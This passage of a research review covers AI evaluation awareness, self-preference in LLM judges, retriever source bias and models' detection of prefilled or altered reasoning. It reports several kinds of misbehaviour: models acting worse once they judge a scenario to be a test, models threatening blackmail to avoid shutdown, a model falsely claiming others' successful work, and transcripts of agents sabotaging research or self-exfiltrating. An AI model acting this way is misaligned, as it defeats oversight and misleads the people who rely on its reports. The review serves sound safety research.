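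Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it might be being tested in about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. In one test, it cited behaviour it found improbable in a real person ("This isn't how people actually change their minds") and suggested that the user was checking whether it would simply agree. Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios about blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. In an explanation quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that the model had often identified these scenarios as tests, so it did not trust the model's behaviour in them to be representative.

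Models suspect a test more often than they say so. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model clearly voiced suspicion mainly in scenarios that hinted at testing or were very extreme, such as one in which it was told that a misaligned AI had stolen it. An analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that it considered the possibility of a test in about 29 percent of transcripts, whether or not it mentioned this. Anthropic found that the more recent Mythos 5.1 voiced suspicion about as often as earlier models did.

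People and models find much the same scenarios artificial. *Do models know when they are being evaluated?* compared how models and human raters labeled scenarios as tests or real use, and found an average correlation of 0.8, although the human raters often disagreed with each other.

Strange scenarios differ from ordinary ones in many ways, so these figures don't isolate improbability. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) comes closer. Petri is a testing tool in which one model, the auditor, simulates the user and the tools for the model under test. Some cues that a scenario is artificial are part of what it is meant to test, such as unusual authority or access to secrets. Others are avoidable, such as implausible user behaviour, inconsistent tool results or an obviously planted temptation. Anthropic tried to remove these by rewriting the scenario instructions and adding a classifier that made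 the auditor revise any implausible message before the tested model received it.

Among Claude models, the new instructions alone reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 21.7 percent, the classifier alone by 37.2 percent and the two together by 47.3 percent. So spoken suspicion fell by nearly half when the scenarios became more plausible, although their central situations stayed much the same. The revisions also made the temptations less conspicuous, and some models then missed them, so the comparison isn't perfect. Anthropic also had no firm evidence about how far unspoken suspicion fell. A later project, *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, reduced spoken suspicion further by repeatedly critiquing and revising the auditor's messages.

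A model can also recognise a test because it is too predictable. Exam questions resemble one another, and a model that has learned from many of them may recognise the format. Gemini 3, for example, can recite a marker string included in a benchmark's files to help developers exclude those files from training data. Suspicion of tests does not seem to be linked to disbelief about dates. In Anthropic's comparison, Gemini 3 Pro voiced suspicion much less often than recent Claude models, although the best-known refusals to accept the year are Gemini's.

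### Is the disbelief reasonable?

There is a simple argument that it is:

1. Most text that looks like this is invented.
2. So this text probably is.

For contrived scenarios, the first premise can be true. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a test, and the model finds proof of a murder in a company's email in 1 percent of tests and in one real conversation in a million. A conversation with that plot is then about ten times as likely to be a test as to be real.

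- Test: 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001
- Real: 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000001

Suppose a user makes a harmful request, which happens in half of all tests and in one real conversation in 200. The probability that the conversation is a test is then about 91 percent. This is the same inference about the source that identified the fabulist as the likely writer of a strange sentence.

- Test: 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005
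- Real: 0.999 × 0.005 ≈ 0.005

In this case, the probability of a test is only 9 percent. Harmful requests are typical of tests, but real conversations are so much more common that most harmful requests come from real users. Models seem to misjudge this. In a study of how to make audits more realistic, Anthropic notes that Claude models often mistake harmful situations for evaluations, so it included real conversations with harmful requests, and with users in vulnerable situations, in its comparison data.

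For news, the first premise holds only in the training data. Every training text set after the cutoff is invented, because it was written before the time it describes. That proportion doesn't apply to search results in 2026, because most pages that report on 2026 were written that year.

ChatGPT's main argument against the Maduro reports was that such a large event would have left traces everywhere. But if a model's training data ended before the reported event and it doesn't search, it will find no traces whether or not the event happened, so their absence is no evidence either way.

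A model with information about its training cutoff should expect surprises. Suppose its training data contains 100 prominent facts, such as who leads which country, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of changing in any month. After 16 months, about 15 will have changed. The chance that all 100 still hold is 0.99^1,600, or about one in ten million. Having no changes is therefore far less likely than any particular change. ChatGPT objected that the presidential address contained too many momentous events to be genuine, but a model whose training data is missing a year of news should expect many such events.

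A model need not believe every surprising report. People do forge news, and a model can reasonably ask for a link or run a search before accepting a pasted article. It should also give more weight to several independent reports than to one, but ChatGPT took the agreement between the reports as a further sign of forgery. One commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* suggests telling models during training that search results will one day surprise them as much as they would surprise someone who had spent months in a cave. Another wonders whether the disbelief is a side effect of training models to resist manipulation through outside text, in which case making them more open to news could weaken that resistance.

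Even a well-founded suspicion that a situation isn't real doesn't determine how a model should act. In the murder example, the scenario is real about one time in eleven, and a model that behaves carelessly because it is probably in a test will do harm in those cases. *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* found that Gemini sometimes took more undesired actions after reasoning that its environment was contrived, typically because it treated the situation as a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. Anthropic now measures how often models take severely harmful actions after concluding that their situation isn't real. Mythos 5.1 did so significantly less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5.

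## Preferring likely text when judging and retrieving

A model can rate a text lower because of how it is written, even when it has interpreted the text correctly and nothing suggests the text is false. This matters because developers use language models as judges, to score answers to a question or pick the better of two or more. These judgments determine leaderboard rankings and provide preference data for training new models. Model judges are popular mainly because they cost less than human graders. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers, and estimated that human graders would have cost at least $5,000.

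Language models used as judges tend to rate their own output above equally good output by others. This self-preference may just be a preference for low perplexity, since a model's own output is easy for it to predict.

### Do judges favour what they find predictable?

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this idea on Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared answers from two models. They had eight of these models judge the same pairs without telling them who had written which answer. Judges often favour whichever answer comes first or second, so each judge saw every pair in both orders. For pairs that included the judge's own answer, the researchers defined its bias as:

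bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people picked it) − P(judge picks the other answer | people picked that one)

GPT-4 chose the same answer as people 94.5 percent of the time when people preferred its own answer, but only 42.5 percent of the time when they preferred the other model's. Its bias score, the difference between these rates, was 0.52, the highest of the eight models. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B also clearly favoured their own answers, and three models had slightly negative scores.

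This measure can exaggerate the bias of a strong model. Suppose GPT-4's answer really is better in 95 percent of pairs, and people choose wrongly in 10 percent of pairs, at random. A perfect judge would agree with people 99 percent of the time when they preferred GPT-4's answer, but only 32 percent of the time when they preferred the other, because most of those choices would be mistakes. Its bias score would be 0.67 even though it had no self-preference. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88 percent of the pairs it judged, so their mistakes could account for some of its bias score of 0.52.

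To look for a cause, Wataoka and colleagues calculated each answer's perplexity under six open models and compared each model's verdicts with people's. Four of the six favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. At the same difference in perplexity, these four made much the same choices whether or not they had written one of the answers. All six models also had lower average perplexity on their own answers. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that judges favour their own text because it is familiar.

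One of their results doesn't fit: oasst-pythia-12b had a slightly negative self-preference score, even though its own answers were easier for it to predict and it favoured low perplexity more than people did. The experiment left out GPT-4, the most biased judge, because the researchers couldn't obtain its perplexities. They added Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, whose verdicts also followed perplexity more closely than people's did, but the dataset had no human verdicts on these models' own answers.

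### Familiarity or recognition?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, propose that language models acting as judges favour their own text because they recognise it. They showed GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of news summaries and asked, in separate prompts, which summary was better and which one the model had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5 percent accuracy. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so with over 90 percent accuracy. Across differently trained versions of these two models, those better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more, and the relationship was roughly linear.

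The researchers accept that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes self-preference. They checked whether the trained models had started to write better summaries, and found that judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries. It is harder to rule out that a model that has learned to pick its own summary in the first task keeps doing so in the second, since both tasks involve choosing one of two summaries.

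The two explanations overlap, since low surprisal is an obvious clue that a text is the judge's own. But familiarity would lead a judge to favour any predictable text, whoever wrote it, as Wataoka and colleagues found, whereas recognition would lead it to favour only text it takes to be its own. Panickssery and colleagues tested this by labelling the summaries with their sources, sometimes with the labels swapped. On one of their two sets of news articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred whichever summary had its own name on it. Familiarity with the text can't explain this, because swapping the labels left the summaries unchanged. On the other set, the labels made no clear difference.

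### Holding quality fixed

A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Probable text is often better, since mistakes and muddled sentences raise perplexity. Wataoka and colleagues accounted for this by comparing the judges' judgments with people's, but Panickssery and colleagues collected no human ratings.

Yang and colleagues matched answers for quality instead. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote none of the answers, scored them from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then judged such pairs in both orders. The researchers took the rate at which a model chose its own answer both times and subtracted the rate at which it chose a given answer both times when it had written neither.

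Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1 percent of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was biased against its own answers, choosing them in 19.3 percent of pairs against a baseline of 42.2 percent. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three showed no significant bias. Familiarity is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Models can generally predict their own text most easily, so if familiarity alone explained the bias, all 20 should have favoured their own answers.

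However, the matching was rough, because the two scorers differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. When a weak model's answer ties with a strong model's on such noisy scores, the weak model's answer is probably overrated, and a fair judge would reject it. This may explain why some small Llama models seemed biased against themselves, but it is a less likely explanation for Claude.

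In a study of models that judge image captions, all 12 favoured their own. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had the models caption 4,500 pictures and score their own and one another's captions, which produced about 1.3 million scores. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's captions, they measured how much higher each judge rated its own captions than the other judges did. When the judges also had human-written captions for comparison, the gap ranged from 0.49 standard deviations for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full marks to one of its own captions that mistook wood for beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture.

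Models with shared origins also tended to favour each other's captions. LLaVA-1.5, for example, rated captions from two successors that had inherited parts of its training highly. Koyama and colleagues suspect that judges favour captions they find probable, but they did not measure the captions' probabilities.

Koyama and colleagues' self-preference results don't directly conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, because the two groups tested different models on very different tasks. Other recent results also vary. *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong sign that its judges were lenient towards models from their own family. Self-preference is evidently common, but its size and even its direction depend on the model, the task and the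 measure.

### Selections without style

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the models' writing from the experiment. They gave ten models a list of 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style for a story, and had them choose the 20 most useful. Every model did this 30 times. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities. Because every model chose from the same sentences, the selections did not differ in writing style. But the models chose differently enough that a simple classifier correctly identified the model behind a selection about half the time, compared with one time in ten by guessing.

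When the judges weren't told which model had made each selection, seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score than the rest. Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher, but other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. After adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, the researchers found an average self-preference of 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that gave nearly every selection the same few scores. A different analysis that kept all ten judges also found no significant self-preference on average. The judges varied a lot, though, so some may still have favoured their own selections and others may have been biased against theirs.

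The researchers then paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally, one made by the judge and one by another model. They showed the judge each selection twice, labelled once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". Judges scored selections 0.43 points higher when they were labelled as the judge's own, and the real source had no significant effect. Compared with their earlier scores without labels, six judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for selections labelled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for those labelled as another model's.

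Chae and colleagues argue that this counts against familiarity, since each judge should have found its own selections the most familiar. The blind test seems to be weaker evidence than they suggest. The perplexity explanation is that judges prefer predictable wording, and since someone else had written every sentence, that preference would also have disappeared. The labels are better evidence because they changed the scores of identical selections, so judges respond to stated authorship whether or not they also respond to perplexity.

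Labels also affected scores when the judges assessed 90 research proposals, after another model had made the proposals' style more uniform. On a scale of 1 to 10, proposals labeled as the judge's own scored about 0.2 points higher overall but 0.12 points lower on feasibility, so the label doesn't raise every score. Naming the model that wrote a text can have a different effect from labeling the text "yours". In the medical study, revealing the models' identities reduced self-preference by about 8 percent.

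### Answers in less common languages

If judges penalise high perplexity, they should also give lower marks to text in languages they know less well. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges in *Fairness or Fluency?*, using multiple-choice questions in English and 14 other languages. In one experiment, a judge chose between a right and a wrong answer, one in English and the other in another language, after being told to ignore the language. When the question was in English, most judges favoured the English answer, whether or not it was correct.

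The researchers then correlated the judges' preferences with their perplexities. For M-Prometheus-14B, a judge built for multilingual use, the correlation was about −0.3 to −0.4, so differences in perplexity accounted for roughly 9 to 16 percent of the variation in its preferences. Adding the language to the calculation explained more of the variation. The gain was largest for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much smaller for Chinese. So a Yoruba answer could lose to an English one even if both were equally predictable to the judge.

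The study may underestimate the effect of perplexity. Before measuring perplexity, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 reword the answers to match each judge's usual phrasing, and they warn that this may have added noise. Average perplexity may also understate how unfamiliar a word in a rare language is, because the later pieces of a split word are often easy to predict from the first. Even so, perplexity is unlikely to be the only reason for the lower marks.

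### Search engines and machine-written text

Many search systems use a neural network called a dense retriever, which turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers and ranks the passages by how closely their lists match the query's. Several studies have found that retrievers rank a passage rewritten by a language model above the human original, although both say the same thing. Researchers call this *source bias*. Machine-written text usually has lower perplexity than human text, so the explanation may be the same as for judges.

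In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2 rewrite passages with varying amounts of randomness. More randomness gave higher perplexity and lower relevance scores. Across these versions, the correlation between average perplexity and average relevance score was stronger than −0.8 in all three datasets. People found little difference in quality between the versions, but small changes in content could still have affected the scores.

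To exclude this possibility, the researchers used a method from economics. They first predicted a passage's perplexity only from whether a person or a model had written it, then measured how relevance scores changed with that prediction. As there are only two kinds of author, the calculation amounts to dividing one difference by another:

effect of perplexity = (machine score − human score) / (machine perplexity − human perplexity)

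If rewriting lowers average perplexity from 30 to 20 and raises the average score from 0.70 to 0.75, the effect is −0.005 per unit of perplexity. Wang and colleagues found a significant negative effect in 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset, and no significant positive effects.

The method works only if rewriting affects the score through perplexity alone. But a rewritten passage may also be shorter, clearer or closer to the query's vocabulary. Any preference for machine-written text, whatever its cause, would appear in this calculation as an effect of perplexity. Wang and colleagues also prove, under strong simplifying assumptions, that changing a passage's representation in a way that makes its words easier to predict raises its relevance score.

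If that were the main cause, retrievers should show the bias before anyone trains them on examples of relevant passages. Xion and Nejdl (2026) found in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* that they don't consistently show it. They mixed human and machine versions of the same scientific abstracts and checked which version of a relevant passage came first. Before this kind of training, the retriever Contriever ranked the human version first for 27.7 percent of queries and the machine version first for 22.7 percent. After training on MS MARCO, a standard collection of queries with relevant passages, it ranked the human version first for 24 percent and the machine version first for 31 percent. Training on a different collection of human-written passages made Contriever strongly favour human text, and training on a machine-written version of that collection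 made it favour machine text.

Xion and Nejdl also measured perplexity with the retriever's own network. In pairs of passages with the same meaning, Contriever scored the one with lower perplexity as more relevant only 42.2 percent of the time, and 46.1 percent after training on MS MARCO, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Measuring these perplexities required reattaching the part of the original language model that predicts words, which may not work well with a retrained network. Still, the result does not support the idea that a retriever favours text that its own network predicts well.

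Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, attribute the preference for machine text that retrievers learn from MS MARCO to its training examples. The passages marked as relevant have lower perplexity and slightly more specific vocabulary than the rest of the collection, and machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same ways. A retriever can therefore learn to treat these features as signs of relevance.

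Across 57.6 million pairs of queries and passages, the correlation between perplexity and relevance score was −0.02 to −0.03. Differences in topic probably account for most of the variation in these scores, so perplexity could matter more when comparing two passages that say the same thing. Still, perplexity seems to be just one of several surface features that the retrievers learned to use.

### Unusual writers and the corrections tested so far

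Which explanation is right matters in practice to people who write in a dialect or a second language. If judges favour only text they recognise as their own, these writers are at a disadvantage against machine-written text but not against other people. If judges favour predictable text in general, these writers could also lose to people with more conventional prose. The best evidence for the second explanation comes from Wataoka and colleagues' pairs in which the judge had written neither answer, though both answers came from other models. Zhou and colleagues' language experiment is closer to these writers' situation, although it compared translated exam answers. The disadvantage is better established in search, where a person's page may rank below a chatbot's rewrite of it, at least with retrievers trained on data like MS MARCO.

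Researchers have tested several corrections.

| Correction | Effect on bias | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Judge relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity separately, then take a majority vote (Yang and colleagues) | Fell by 31.5% on average among strongly biased judges | Most of the bias remained |
| Combine the scores of five judges (Koyama and colleagues) | Ratings of each model's captions deviated by −0.90 to 0.67, against 0.86 to 3.03 when models rated themselves | Needs five models; agreement with people rose slightly on one benchmark and fell on another |
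| Subtract the estimated effect of perplexity from search scores (Wang and colleagues) | Usually shrank, but sometimes reversed to favour human text | Usually a small loss of search quality |
| Train the retriever to tell relevant passages only from passages relevant to other queries (Huang and colleagues) | Fell from 0.097 to 0.023 on a scale up to 1 | Less accurate search |
| Remove the part of a passage's representation that separates machine from human text (Huang and colleagues) | Between 10% and 67% of the original bias remained, depending on the retriever | Needs sample pairs of human and machine text |

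*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding the models' names barely reduced self-preference, which persisted in seven of eight judges with or without a scoring guide. A developer can stop judges from scoring their own answers, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) does, but a judge may still favour models from its own family. Wataoka and colleagues suggest giving a judge's score less weight when it finds the answer especially predictable, but did not test this.

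Combining judges reduces self-preference because each judge favours a different model, so the biases partly cancel. It would probably help someone writing in Yoruba less, because if every judge on the panel gives Yoruba text a lower score, the average score will be lower too.

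## Text placed in the model's own turn

Chae and colleagues found that judges gave a selection a higher score when it was labelled as their own. A prefill has a similar effect, since it puts foreign text in the model's own turn. Developers use prefills to study situations that a model would rarely get into by itself, such as being halfway through sabotage. They also edit chains of thought to find out which steps matter or to steer a model away from harm. These methods assume that the model treats inserted words much like its own. If it recognises them as foreign or gives them less weight, the results may be a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour.

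### What a model has to go on

A language model has no record of which words it produced, because it predicts from the text so far, whoever wrote it. So any evidence of authorship must come from the text itself and from how well that text fits what the model would have written.

A reply's opening can be strong evidence that it was prefilled. Suppose one reply in 1,000 contains a prefill, and a certain 25-token opening has probability 2⁻⁵⁰ under the model's own distribution and 2⁻³⁰ under the prefill writers' distribution. The odds that this opening was prefilled are then about 1,000 to 1.

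- The model's own words: 0.999 × 2⁻⁵⁰
- A prefill: 0.001 × 2⁻³⁰

The second number is about 1,050 times the first, so anyone who knew these probabilities could be 99.9 percent sure that the opening was a prefill. That conclusion depends on the ratio, not on the surprisal of 50 bits, as it did with the careful writer and the fabulist. A model computes the first probability as it reads, but it has to guess at the second, and it may not be able to use either when asked who wrote the text. G. and Lindsey found that Llama-3.1-70B could report some prefills in a different way, by comparing the inserted text with the topic it had already chosen.

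### How often models notice

To measure detection, researchers need prefills that a model would disagree with but that aren't harmful, since a model may reject harmful text whoever wrote it. Wang and colleagues, in their study of prefill awareness, used questions of taste. GPT-5 wrote 1,527 either-or questions, such as whether to choose indie games or blockbusters, and seven versions of each. The researchers kept a question for a model only if it chose the same option all seven times. Claude Opus 4.5 was consistent on 652 questions, and eight models had enough stable preferences for the experiment.

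In the main test, each model wrote the prefills itself, on request, arguing for the option it did not prefer. The researchers then put this text in one of three places:

- *In the reasoning.* An unfinished passage of reasoning leans towards the other option. Closed models don't allow changes to their real reasoning, so for these the passage stood in a visible block at the start of the reply.
- *At the start of the answer.* About 25 words argue for the other option and break off in the middle of a sentence.
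- *In an earlier reply.* A complete answer chooses the other option, and the user then asks for one final choice.

The researchers measured resistance by having GPT-5 judge whether the model's final choice moved away from the inserted text. To measure detection, they then asked the model whether all its earlier words were its own, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" immediately.

| Where Claude Opus 4.5 received the text | Detected | Detected, but followed anyway | Not detected, but not followed |
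|---|---|---|---|
| In the reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| At the start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| In an earlier reply | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus missed most of the insertions, but it never flagged an unaltered reply as not its own, so its flags were reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89 percent of insertions in the reasoning and 66 percent at the start of the answer, with a few false alarms. Four of the eight models detected almost no insertions.

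Opus moved away from the inserted reasoning in 49 percent of cases, but in about half, a few inserted sentences reversed a preference that had held across seven wordings of the question.

Across all models, places and directions of argument, the correlation between detection and resistance was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Four models lower this figure because they moved away from some insertions despite hardly ever detecting one. But the table shows that detection and resistance also occurred separately within a single model. When Opus detected inserted text, it was most likely to follow it if the text began its answer, perhaps because it had to finish a half-written sentence before it could change direction. When the inserted text was an earlier reply, Opus could give its usual answer to the new question, and it often did so without any sign of having noticed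 the insertion.

The researchers asked about authorship after the model had replied, so the model could treat its own change of mind as a clue that text had been inserted. In one case, the inserted reasoning leaned towards saltwater, but Opus then chose freshwater. Asked about this later, it cited the contradiction as evidence of tampering. When Opus detected insertions in an earlier reply, it cited contradictions in half of its explanations. In such cases, resisting the insertion may have led Opus to detect it, rather than the reverse.

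### Style and preference

Wang and colleagues next had four other models reword the inserted texts, each in its own style, while keeping the position and arguments the same. This is close to the comparison needed to test for discounting.

The rewording made the three Claude models much more likely to detect the insertion. It multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus, enough to raise a detection rate of 20 percent to about 54 percent. The odds rose by a factor of 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Haiku 4.5. However, after accounting for which option the text favoured, the rewording had practically no overall effect on how much the models resisted following the text.

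The researchers didn't measure surprisal, so they can't show how much less probable the rewording made each text. The pattern also didn't always hold. Rewording didn't change how often Gemini 3 Flash detected insertions, and Gemini resisted the start of an answer 21 percentage points less often when GPT-4o-mini had reworded it.

More extreme styles show how much the threshold varies between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote the texts as pirate talk, as capitals with exclamation marks, and as cutesy internet slang full of stuttering and "uwu". Opus detected about nine in ten of each kind. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, detected 33 percent of the pirate texts, 1 percent of the capitals and 96 percent of the slang. DeepSeek V3 detected none of the pirate texts or capitals and 7.5 percent of the slang. These styles may have led some models to play a character, which would make the figures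 hard to compare with the others. Still, DeepSeek V3 accepted all the pirate texts as its own, although it hardly ever produces pirate talk when discussing balcony plants.

Preference had the opposite pattern. The odds of resistance were 6.5 to 32 times higher when the text argued against the model's preference than when it argued for it, while detection changed much less. This is partly built into the measure, since a model that prefers indie games has no reason to abandon a text that favours them. In a further test limited to opposing texts, which avoids that problem, Opus resisted more often the more consistently it had chosen an option beforehand, but its detection rate stayed about the same. A firm prior answer thus helps a model resist a prefill, much as it does with a false document.

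The difference was even clearer on questions with more at stake. Wang and colleagues used 331 questions about power-seeking, deception and everyday morality. They measured detection by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of insertions a model disowns and the share of untouched replies it accepts. Guessing gives 50 percent. With insertions in the reasoning, Opus's resistance was 87 percent, up from 49 percent on the questions of taste, but its balanced accuracy was only 53 percent, down from 67. When it objected openly, it blamed a leading question or called the earlier text its own mistake. For example, after a prefilled reply condemned waking a niece for school, Opus said that waking her was fine and that its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree".

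### Asked and unasked

All these detection rates depend on how Opus is asked. When Wang and colleagues asked whether it had written every word, without mentioning tampering, its accuracy fell in every condition. When they mentioned tampering and let it reason before answering, its balanced accuracy on opposing insertions in the reasoning rose from 72 to 96 percent. So the one-word answers understate what Opus can work out from the text.

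A warning at the start of the conversation also helped, raising Opus's detection of opposing texts by 24 to 28 percentage points and its resistance by 17 to 45 points. But it also made Opus more suspicious of genuine earlier replies, which it moved away from in 12 percent of cases instead of 1 percent.

Models rarely mention text inserted in their own turn unless they are asked or warned about it. In a separate experiment, researchers replaced one assistant reply in each of 198 conversations from public datasets with text from another source. Fourteen models rated how likely it was that someone had inserted the reply. Claude Opus 4.6 would rate a replaced reply as more suspicious than an original about 80 percent of the time, while three older GPT models more often suspected the original. The tested models hadn't written the original replies either, so the experiment measures whether a model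 notices a break in a conversation, not whether it recognises its own writing.

The researchers then had the same models continue the conversations, 38,808 times in total. Every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1 percent of its continuations. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, the replacement was an irrelevant apology about LangChain, a software tool. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of tampering at 100 percent when asked, but when it only had to continue the conversation, it sensibly ignored the apology and responded to the user's distress.

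In a more troubling example, a casual conversation about crime near an address in Richmond, Virginia, the replacement was a formal list of resources. Claude Sonnet 4 gave an 85 percent probability of tampering and cited the change of style. But when it continued the conversation, it wrote in the same formal style instead of the casual style of the genuine replies, which shows that a model can identify a feature as foreign and still imitate it.

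### Clues unrelated to authorship

A correct "not me" doesn't prove that a model noticed the text wasn't in its own style. A language model sorted the clues cited in a sample of Opus's explanations for its verdicts. For insertions in the reasoning, 97 percent of the explanations cited an odd structure, mostly the visible tag that opened the reasoning block, which Opus rarely writes in reply to casual questions. The tag alone can't have led Opus to reject a reply if all the untouched replies resembled the published examples, because those also contain the tag and Opus accepted them. Explanations given after a verdict may also leave out what led to it.

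Hidden formatting caused a worse problem. The researchers ran some of their tests with Inspect, a testing program from the UK AI Security Institute. When it reloaded saved conversations, it sometimes added hidden tags containing encoded data to replies by GPT-5.2. The program's normal display didn't show the tags, but Opus 4.5 received them and cited them as evidence that it hadn't written the text. In about 100 ordinary chats, it disowned 34 percent of the transcripts with the tags and 10 percent of those without them. The tags did not have this effect on programming tasks.

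Whether work succeeded can also mislead a model about who wrote it. On SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. Shown a successful solution by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini claimed to "remember the whole thinking process". A model that disowns failed work may seem to recognize its own writing if the other model's attempts fail more often. Claude Opus 4.6 instead disowned nearly all the solutions, including most of its own successful ones.

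Performance also varied with the kind of transcript. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80 percent on the programming tasks and 52 percent on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 had 41 percent on the programming tasks and 74 percent on the chats. A general ability to recognise one's own text should carry over better from one kind of transcript to the other.

These clues make the study's most alarming figure hard to interpret. Opus 4.5 denied writing 88 percent of transcripts in which an AI agent does something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's control. It was right, since another model had written all of them. But Wang and colleagues had no transcripts of comparable misconduct by Opus itself, so they couldn't check whether it would deny writing those too. A model that refuses to continue such a transcript may have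 noticed the prefill, or it may object to the conduct.

### Alterations to a chain of thought

Chains of thought are repetitive and often change direction, so inserted text may be less noticeable there than in a short answer. In an informal experiment in 2025, researchers told two open models that somebody would alter their reasoning in half of the trials, then replaced one sentence of it with "I'm a pirate!". DeepSeek R1 reported the alteration in 42 percent of cases, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in 1.4 percent. When the researchers instead replaced a sentence with a paraphrase and asked the models to identify it, both did about as well as random guessing.

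The low figure for gpt-oss-120b may partly reflect confusion, because the researchers had trouble getting it to understand that anyone could alter its reasoning. DeepSeek R1 also gave false alarms. When its instructions gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose, it reported tampering in 20 percent of untampered cases, apparently because it mistook its own muddled reasoning for interference.

Models can also notice inserted text that is fluent and relevant. In another test, DeepSeek R1 had instructions to play a harmful medical assistant and to call out any thoughts that weren't its own. The researchers inserted a fluent reminder to give accurate and ethical advice, which was relevant to the medical question but contradicted the instructions. R1 rejected it as foreign in 38 percent of cases, with 2 percent false alarms, and the share of harmful answers fell only from 100 to 92 percent.

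*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test on gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a large Qwen3 model. The researchers changed half of the chains of thought on science, general knowledge and mathematics questions, and left the rest alone. Without a warning, the models detected the changes no better than chance. A warning usually made them only slightly better than chance, and the difference was often not statistically significant. Even when the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning, most results on the science and general knowledge questions were not significantly better than chance.

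The models did no better on their own reasoning than on another model's. On the general knowledge questions, some were more accurate on the other model's reasoning, but none of the differences was significant. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models detect oddities in reasoning in general and don't recognise their own reasoning. For final answers, by contrast, Panickssery and colleagues found that models could often pick out their own summaries. Napa and colleagues' results are consistent with the finding that Claude models noticed a change of style in short texts, because the open models in that study were mostly poor at detection too. Napa and colleagues couldn't test the leading closed models because the developers don't allow changes to the models' reasoning.

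The models noticed some kinds of changes far more often than others. In a further test, the researchers told the models that somebody had changed one step and asked them to find it. When the change was an added sentence about the Amazon rainforest, the models found it in 42.5 to 89.5 percent of cases on the general knowledge questions. They found a paraphrased or deleted step in only a few percent of cases. When the change was a sentence added by another model that was about the problem but didn't follow from the step before, they found it at a rate well below chance.

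There were some impressive exceptions. Kimi detected that a chain of thought discussed answer options A to G and then skipped to I. It also found one paraphrased step because the discussion of every other option used the same formula, "This means". In both cases, the rest of the text provided a pattern for comparison. The rainforest sentence also broke a pattern, by changing the subject. These models usually miss improbable sentences that don't break an obvious pattern.

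### Does inserted reasoning count for less?

An insertion that goes unnoticed could still have less influence than the model's own words. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a scenario where an AI assistant reads in company emails that it will be shut down and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this by expressing doubt, raising an ethical concern or suggesting a pause.

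The researchers wrote the off-policy sentences by hand or took them from another model's reasoning or a different run of the same model. They got the on-policy sentences by resampling, which meant stopping the reasoning at a certain point, having the model write many possible next sentences, and selecting those whose meaning was close to what they wanted.

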